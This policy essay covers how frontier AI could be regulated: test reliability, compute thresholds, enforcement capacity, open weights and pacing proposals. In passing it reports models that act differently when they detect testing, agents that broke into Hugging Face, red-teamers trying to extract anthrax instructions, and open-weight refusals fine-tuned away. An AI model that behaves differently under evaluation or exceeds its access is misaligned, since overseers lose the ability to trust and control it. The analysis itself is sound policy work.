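A model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. If customers gave it 100 million tasks a day, it could fail 30,000 times a day. That many failures might be tolerable if each were a bad restaurant recommendation, but not if even one could start an epidemic.

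The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis that seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help catch a case early. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected users to have them. Frontier models are even harder to test because some can detect when they are being tested.

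Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risks of AI are hard to establish before deployment, which is a reason to distrust a licence that depends on tests. They conclude that governments should put less effort into approving models in advance and more into resilience. Critics of conditional rules start from the same difficulty but conclude that governments should restrict development.

Supporters of licensing can reply that governments regulated other technologies before anyone understood them well. The United States began certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, decades before two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight in 1954. Investigators repeatedly pressurised a Comet's fuselage in a water tank until it failed from metal fatigue, and designers changed how they built cabins. Drug regulators also do not require an explanation of how a medicine works. Aspirin had been on sale for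 about 70 years when researchers explained its main effect in 1971.

Regulation can be useful before regulators fully understand a technology. But aviation regulators learned from accidents that killed dozens of people at a time, so others survived to correct the mistakes. Drug trials also limit harm, by giving a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands of people. Releasing an AI product gradually can limit harm that depends on how many people use it. It does much less to limit harm from a virus that spreads or a program that copies itself.

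Laboratories handle dangerous germs by containing them, without having to show that the germs are safe. A law could similarly let companies develop models of unknown danger as long as they contained them. This is probably the most promising kind of condition for development, because engineers can partly determine whether a model is contained. Someone would still have to check the containment, and containment failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

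Amodei wants AI law to follow the example of aviation, but he acknowledges that this may not be enough for long. He writes that the most powerful systems might become more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes, perhaps relatively soon, and that more aggressive measures might then be necessary. He would design policies for the dangers now emerging and prepare to respond faster later. This plan is reasonable if people can recognise when the change has happened, which again depends on good tests.

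### Whether the law can keep up

Legal scholars call the lag of law behind technology the "pacing problem". The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, for example, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one after such models became prominent, and the Commission could enforce it only from August 2026. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the rate used earlier, a bill that took two years to pass would apply to models that handle tasks 64 times as long as when it was drafted.

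Legislators can reduce the lag by letting an agency update the details of the rules. Bank supervision in the United States goes further. Examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, read internal records and can act against an "unsafe or unsound" practice even if no rule specifically forbids it. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to place permanently inside AI companies could do similar work if they reported to an authority with comparable powers.

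Bank supervisors can still fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings outstanding, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not been forceful enough about the problems they found. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would have to grant powers over AI clearly. Delegation deals fairly well with slow legislation but does not solve the testing problem. Bank examiners can measure capital and cash in widely accepted ways, whereas an AI supervisor would have no comparable measure for loss of control.

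Governments can also act very quickly without published rules, as the US administration did against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* criticises the administration for publishing no text to analyse, even though its action had forced Anthropic to withdraw the models worldwide. Such speed is useful in an emergency, but a company cannot comply in advance with a rule that nobody has stated.

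### Companies that help to write the rules

The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* points out that legislators who know little about AI tend to turn to the companies they want to regulate. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling as an example. After the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, federal investigators found that the agency had accepted gifts from oil companies and rubber-stamped inspection reports.

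Capture made that agency too lenient, but it can also produce rules that keep competitors out. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) notes that in 40 years the US Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major airline. Only lenient rules would support the conclusion that regulation permits dangerous development, because rules that shut out newcomers might be unfair and still slow AI down.

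In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that damaged start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). In March 2026 Sacks complained that Anthropic wanted to make companies get Washington's permission before releasing models or selling chips. He acknowledged that its motives might be ideological (MRC Free Speech America, *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic’s Regulatory Plot*, 2026). After Amodei proposed in September that the leading companies slow down together, Sacks accused them of trying to form a cartel. He also denied that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an outside evaluator,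 was independent of Anthropic.

Parts of the charge are hard to dismiss. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, when he was offering to help Congress regulate social media in 2018, admitted that a large company like his could cope with new rules more easily than a small one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that some of METR's funding comes from people close to Anthropic's leadership, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in does little to test its independence from Anthropic, because the agents involved belonged to Anthropic's main rival.

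Amodei answered a renewed attack in August by saying that his proposals exempt smaller firms, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). In a post reproduced by The Code, he added that he had asked for stricter tests of frontier models than of others, and that pacing would restrain the best models while letting challengers catch up. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, does exempt companies with less revenue from its heavier duties. Townhall also complained that Amodei's September essay ignored product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. His November essay does address liability, saying that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued, in a passage thezvi quotes with approval.

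The economist Alex Tabarrok has also rejected the charge. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, his fellow blogger Cowen (2026) agrees that the standard theory of capture does not apply here, and offers rivalry as a better explanation. Cowen thinks each company's leader sincerely believes the world would be best served if his own company won. He concludes that people should believe these leaders' claims of altruism, even though the claims align with their selfish interests.

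Alexander (2026) observes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had those companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

These replies are persuasive about motives, but capture does not require bad motives. Economists speak of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the smugglers and preachers who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and the R Street Institute applies the idea to AI safety, where the same person may have both the moral and the financial motive. Looking at what companies ask for is more useful than judging their motives. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have made it difficult for the government to block a model. Time magazine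 reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. These examples support the premise better than Sacks's accusations do, because both companies were seeking lighter control over themselves.

Public scrutiny can limit this influence, as it did when Anthropic agreed to revise its draft. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but warns against leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Avoiding this requires officials and outside experts who know enough to write the rules themselves, but the companies can usually pay such people more.

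### What the argument proves

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is a matter of probability. Suppose that 5 per cent of new frontier models are dangerous and that the required tests miss one dangerous model in ten. The chance that regulators will permit at least one dangerous model among the next 40 is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)^40 ≈ 18 per cent

If the tests miss half of the dangerous models, the chance is 64 per cent, and with no tests it is 87 per cent. Imperfect rules are therefore much better than none, and people who accept the argument have good reason to support them until something safer is available. But if one mistake could be irreversible, even a chance of 18 per cent is far too high.

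The argument applies when developers can get permission even though nobody can reliably judge their evidence. An authority could avoid this problem by refusing permission whenever the evidence is inadequate, but licensing that strict is in effect a moratorium.

The argument also does not prove that a slowdown, a halt or any other particular alternative would work. If its premises hold, they prove only that conditional permission is unsafe for the most dangerous kinds of AI development. A ban on large training runs, for example, avoids having to judge each model, but legislators would still have to keep its limit up to date while companies lobbied over the wording. Some of the difficulties that make conditional rules unreliable could therefore weaken a ban as well, and the argument does not settle whether stopping AI is easier than regulating it.

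## Why limits on AI are hard to enforce

A licence and a ban both depend on someone finding out when a company has broken the rules. Police can measure a driver's speed, but no instrument measures how dangerous an AI model is, so legislators have to base the limit on something else that officials can measure.

### Counting computation

Most frontier AI laws count training computation. The approximation in the first section gives the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, and an official can check it against the hardware:

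training FLOP ≈ chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × seconds

Ten thousand chips, each rated at 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40 per cent of that, perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. A company that wanted to understate the computing used in a training run would also have to explain its electricity bills and chip orders.

A company knows in advance how much computation a training run will use, which matters most to people who want to stop a dangerous run before it produces anything. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, based on computation because tests for dangerous abilities miss kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

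*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training computation "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Computation is a rough guide to a model's capabilities, which are a rough guide to the harm it might cause.

### How a threshold ages

Engineers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ today will take, after t years,

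C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

If training efficiency improved threefold a year, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 9) after two years. With a sixfold yearly improvement, it would take about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP (10^25 ÷ 36). Either way, a company could match the models the EU's threshold was meant to cover while staying far below it. The table converts these totals into chips, using the same assumptions as before.

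| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after two years | Chips for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 280 |
| 9 times | 1.2 × 10^23 | 120 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3 |

These rates come from published estimates. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models on a single scale, has a central estimate of 6. Its estimate for only the most efficient models is about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

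One reason for the spread is that progress has been uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The gains also depend on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put them at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year, but for very small runs they could be as low as 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. Those runs used about a billionth of the EU's threshold, so the slower rate may not apply to small clusters. Another invention like the transformer could also make any threshold obsolete suddenly.

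Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability about 15-fold in two years, so a $100 million training run would cost less than $7 million. The computation used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models every year, but it also misses a growing number that are as capable as the ones it was written for.

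Officials can lower the threshold. The European Commission can do this by a delegated act, which does not require Parliament to pass a new law. To keep up with a threefold yearly improvement, it would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every 25 months, or about every 15 months if the improvement were sixfold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower the threshold when a model matches the best earlier performance on a broad set of tests with less computation, leaving a wide safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

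Lowering the threshold should work for several years, but each cut extends the rules to smaller developers, most of them harmless. After four tenfold cuts the threshold would be 10^21 FLOP, which a single chip could perform in about a month, and an authority could hardly inspect everyone who owned one. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours halting frontier development, thinks controlling AI by limiting computation would probably become infeasible at about that point. He would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Officials might then have to track researchers and interview them about their work, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

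### Computation spent after training

A model can also do better if it uses more computation while it runs, a stage that engineers call inference. It may reason at greater length or make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts are most useful where success is easy to recognise, such as when someone is trying to break into a computer.

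Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's threshold, the reporting rule in a since-revoked US executive order, and Britain's emerging framework all ignore the computation a model uses when answering. He suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single attempt might require only 10^24 when it can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but OpenAI's o1-mini is a real example of a small model improving in this way.

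Adding inference to the compute total would not help much. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it produces. If its customers received 10 trillion tokens a day, it would use 10^25 FLOP every five days, even if they only asked for ordinary things like recipes and homework help. The compute used on a single task would be a better warning sign, but only whoever runs the model can see that, and looking closely at what customers ask raises privacy problems.

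Cloud companies could check the identity of large customers and keep records, as banks do. Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or limiting inference and judged that 15 use technology already in commercial use. A second person rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five. The methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. Ansari considers none of them adequate against a state that runs its own models. Barnett adds that if a dangerous amount of inference needs many chips, it may be possible only in large data centres, which authorities would be watching anyway.

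Regulators can also combine several criteria. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes using computation to identify models that need scrutiny, and capabilities to decide which of them need more safeguards. An outdated computation threshold is then less of a problem for conditional rules, provided officials can also identify dangerous models below it, as the Commission can. A simple cap on training has no second stage, so it doesn't address models trained below the limit.

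### What capability tests can show

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they tried a custom algorithm. Such tests can show that safeguards can fail, but an unsuccessful attack doesn't show that they would hold against someone with more time or different tools.

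Tests for dangerous skills have the same weakness. They show the minimum a model can do, and someone may get more out of it later by connecting it to better software or giving it more time. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. The results can therefore give good reason to restrict a model but only weak reason to release it.

Capability tests also become outdated. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions published in November 2023, GPT-4 got 39 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for experts in the subjects. Within a year OpenAI reported that its o1 model had overtaken the experts, and the best models have since passed 90 per cent. Once most new models score near the top, the test can no longer distinguish between them. A law that defined a capability limit as a score on a named test would soon have this problem, and developers could train their models on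 similar questions.

An authority can keep its test questions secret and replace them regularly, but it then has to work out what score on the new test is equivalent to the limit on the old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a method that could help, because it places models that took different tests on the same scale. The scale measures general capability, though, so it could miss a model that is unremarkable overall but very good at finding weaknesses in software.

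Better testing also takes time, which companies are reluctant to spend. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that competition had become so fierce that companies did not seem to be spending enough time testing their models, according to Newmoney's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. An authority could require a minimum testing period and access to a version of the model without its safeguards. Testers would then find more of the model's dangerous abilities, but they still could not prove that they had found them all.

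### What an authority sees before release

Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. A government can notice the data centre where a company trains a model, but it has no comparable way to notice that the model is now helping to write its successor. The EU AI Act's coverage of such internal deployment is debatable. Its recitals exempt some purely internal uses, but Ansari cites legal research that finds only narrow exceptions. He adds that nobody has properly worked out how the Act's duties would apply to a model in use. California requires only summaries of the risks. Officials therefore depend heavily on what companies tell them.

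Companies may not know enough about their own systems to keep regulators informed. Virkkunen said that recent incidents showed developers were not always aware of what their agents were doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have missed, even if the law requires them to report.

A regulator may not get access to a model even when it knows which one it wants to examine. After the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos, the EU waited months for a chance to test it, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). In the United States, a senator wrote to the White House in June about reports that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had been ordered to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).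 If the reports are right, other governments and the public would learn less even from tests that did take place.

Employees can fill some of these gaps. The European Commission has opened a confidential channel for AI workers to report illegal conduct, and it may interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). It has another channel for firms that build on someone else's model and notice a problem with it (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). Whistleblowing is particularly useful against a concealed training run, because many people would have to take part in one. Similarly, Barnett argues that others would probably notice if the best researchers disappeared into a secret government programme, because so few people can advance the frontier.

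Whistleblowers are less helpful with internal deployment. An employee who reports that an unreleased model is doing most of a company's research may be describing something legal. And as models take over more of the research, fewer people will be able to see what is happening. A law could address the first problem by requiring companies to disclose their internal use of models in detail, which would make concealing it an offence.

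### Foreign developers and open weights

The European Commission has little power over a foreign company that does no business in the EU. Open weights make enforcement harder still, because people in a country can use a model even if its developer has no customers, office or servers there.

The American government often examines open-weight models only after they are public. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assessed it afterwards, according to the NIST website. Such an assessment can warn users and help defenders prepare, but it cannot bring back copies that people have already downloaded. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible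 to reverse.

Safeguards inside an open model do not last either, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. This kind of retraining, known as fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a 10^25 FLOP model, that is at most 100 chips for a month, and removing refusals usually takes far less. A cloud company can still check users who rent its computers, but not those who run the model at home.

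How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in November 2024 that the gap was about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average gap at about three months. At the four-month doubling rate used earlier, a one-year gap means that closed models can handle tasks eight times as long as open models can, and a three-month gap means 1.7 times as long. Both estimates predate the rapid progress of 2026, and they may understate the gap in practical ability because developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests.

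If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, a government that restricts only closed models delays new capabilities by only a few months. The delay may be somewhat longer in practice, because open developers often train their models on the output of closed ones and would have less to copy.

A country can require its own developers to offer a model through a controlled interface first and publish the weights only if no serious misuse has come to light. This rule preserves most of the benefits of open weights, including the chance for outsiders to study the model, but it doesn't bind developers in other countries. Hosting sites and cloud companies could refuse to carry a forbidden foreign model, which would deter casual users more than determined ones. To stop such a model from being trained abroad, a government would need control over the supply of chips or an agreement with the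 developer's government.

### The people who do the enforcing

When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Other counts differ a little. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance, while Virkkunen told Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

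Suppose companies release 20 frontier models a year and a thorough evaluation of each takes six people two months. Evaluating them all would take 20 person-years, more than half of what a 36-person unit can do in a year, not counting the time needed to investigate incidents and read safety reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the office should therefore concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

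Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety and compliance units together had 71 in the summer of 2026. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, if the budget allows, which would still leave the units roughly 50 short of the recommendation.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the institute started with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million, and with more freedom from normal civil service procedures. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. But Britain has no frontier AI law for the institute to enforce, so it relies on companies letting it test their models.

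CAISI's budget is smaller. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) describes a plan to increase it from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The EU's national authorities, which will enforce most of the rules on particular uses of AI, were also slow to start. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list of them covered eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

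More money would help, and a fee on frontier developers could provide it without burdening small firms. American drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992. Hiring is harder to fix because few people can evaluate a frontier model and AI companies want the same people. The experts on the Commission's Scientific Panel can advise the AI Office, but they do not replace its permanent staff.

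Another partial solution is paid secondments, in which an engineer from a company or university works for the regulator for a year or two and the regulator pays enough to make the move affordable. Britain's institute already employs many people who used to work at OpenAI and Google, and their experience is a large part of its strength. But someone who expects to go back to OpenAI may hesitate to recommend action against it. The regulator would have to keep secondees away from their employers' cases, and perhaps from those of direct rivals too. Because there are so few frontier developers, this would exclude company engineers from much of the work that most needs their skills, so university researchers may be the better source.

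## Slowing development by law: waiting periods and capability limits

Under a pacing rule, a company keeps training better models but takes longer over each generation. A halt would stop this training entirely, while a rule that only delays release would not slow the company's internal research.

thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a comparison by Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. A pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not fitting a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. It is much less clear how anyone would measure the speed.

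Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from safety law. Someone who dislikes detailed safety requirements might still want slower progress, because it gives people who defend computer networks time to react and makes a drastic government crackdown less likely. Leicht describes three ways a government could pace AI development: limit the resources that go into it, make companies pass a safety standard before going further, or allow only so much progress in a given time. Dario Amodei's proposed law relies on safety standards and a limit on the rate of progress, and avoids limits on resources.

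### From three steps to five principles

When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little sense in it, because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well. He wrote in September 2026 that studying their safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

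Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, which did little damage but might have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

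The first of three steps in Amodei's September plan was for each frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. They would also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Infobae's *Cuando la IA corre más rápido que el derecho* (2026) describes Amodei's "employee-like access" as a desk, a badge, a company computer and permissions similar to those of the internal risk teams. Without such access for evaluators, a company that slowed down could not tell whether its rivals had done the same.

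Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei admitted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, but President Trump rejected it.

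The essay of 30 November turned this plan into five principles for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has begun to follow some of them voluntarily, though Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment of alignment, monitoring and security whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally; disclosure of serious incidents | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs |
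| Testing and audit | Tests by a government agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block release, training or internal use | Works with METR and with the British and American testing institutes |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
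| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety | Has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

The power to block training and internal use is an important change from the aviation-style law Amodei proposed in June, which would have let the government block only releases. This power would cover the stage when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and when a company can use one model to build the next.

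### How a waiting period works

The waiting period starts when a company finishes training a significantly more capable frontier model. For the next 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends the period, the company's researchers may use the new model only for safety work, and outside evaluators can study it. The company can still use older models for capability research during this time.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait is meant to keep a self-reinforcing process from accelerating out of control and to give people time to understand each model before it helps design another.

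Suppose that each generation of models takes T days to develop and that no work on the next one can begin until a wait of w days is over. Each generation then takes T + w days, so the rate of progress falls by

w ÷ (T + w)

If a generation normally takes 180 days, a 90-day wait lengthens it to 270 and cuts the rate by a third. Anthropic's 14-day wait cuts it by about 7 per cent. The same wait cuts the rate by a larger share if AI makes each generation quicker to develop.

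| Time to develop a generation | Cut from a 14-day wait | Cut from a 60-day wait | Cut from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 60 days | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| 30 days | 32% | 67% | 75% |

The best argument for the proposal is that a waiting period would limit the pace of development however fast research became. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait would allow up to 26.

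In practice the cut would be smaller, because work does not stop during the wait. Suppose the new model would let researchers work s times as fast as they do with the old one. During a wait of w days they still get through w ÷ s days' worth of the work that they would have done with the new model, so the time lost is only

w × (1 − 1 ÷ s)

If the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 90-day wait adds 30 days to development. A 180-day generation then takes 210 days, and the rate of development falls by about 14 per cent instead of 33. Anthropic's 14-day wait adds less than five days, which lowers the rate by about 2.5 per cent. If the new model tripled the speed of research, the 90-day wait would add 60 days. A wait therefore slows development most when research is much faster with each new model than with the last, which is also when an uncontrolled acceleration is most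 likely.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effect with a more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

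Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's version applies only to models that are "significantly" more capable, so a company could use a series of modest upgrades without waiting for any of them. A law could close this gap by comparing each upgrade with the last model that completed a wait.

### Capability thresholds or limits on computation

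Amodei's fifth principle leaves the capability thresholds to an agency such as CAISI, and Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no values.

In June, Anthropic had proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wanted to eventually replace the computation test with a capability test, because dangerous models will probably need less computation over time. A capability threshold also rewards good safety work, since a company that makes enough progress on safety can continue.

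Limits on computation could still slow development considerably. Suppose a law allowed the largest training run to grow by 58 per cent a year, or tenfold every five years, in place of the recent fivefold growth each year. If training methods also became three times as efficient every year, the effective size of the largest run would grow by

1.58 × 3 ≈ 4.7-fold a year, instead of 5 × 3 = 15-fold

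Companies would respond by working harder on efficiency. Lifland favours a cap on all the computation a company spends on AI research, which would restrict efficiency work too, because researchers need computation to test new methods. But Leicht thinks companies could get around limits on resources fairly easily. A company might, for instance, describe research as a service to customers.

The disagreement is mainly about whether an agency can judge a model's capabilities and safeguards. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, also of the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to do this reliably. They fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as quoted in Common Dreams. A cap on computation is cruder, but officials could enforce one before they knew how to judge models reliably. Capability thresholds are the better long-term aim, but on present evidence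 they would need a cap or a waiting period to back them up.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles. Under the first, developers would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. The second would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

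The second principle is close to Amodei's fifth. The first goes further than anything in his list, because OpenAI argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so good alignment would not be enough to justify unlimited progress. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote that this was not a natural position for him to be excited about, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

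To measure how capable a model is, OpenAI suggests perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. Suppose a text consists of three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.92

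The perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for this measure eight days earlier. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives results for the company's models on its internal code.

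| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki argues that ordinary tests become outdated as models improve, whereas perplexity has kept its meaning over the years researchers have tracked it. Perplexity may also suit a pacing rule better than computation does, because it reflects gains from more efficient training methods. But Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at a score of 0.7, and nobody predicted which would appear at 0.76. A limit at a given score would therefore be a guess about where the danger starts.

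He also concedes that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases what the model can do but does not improve its score. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they were released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, the agreement would have permitted almost everything OpenAI achieved in those years. This is a serious weakness in a measure meant to limit capabilities, so the other tests would matter a great deal.

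Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. In the example, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1/16. Another model might give it exactly the same probability but divide it into four tokens instead of three. Its log-perplexity would be

2.77 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.69

so it would appear to have reached Pachocki's next range without predicting the text any better. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggests measuring uncertainty per byte of text, which removes this distortion. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for one of its own models, which is directly comparable because OpenAI let it use the same test data and the model divides text in the same way. For a law, someone independent would need to hold the test data, or a company could train on them.

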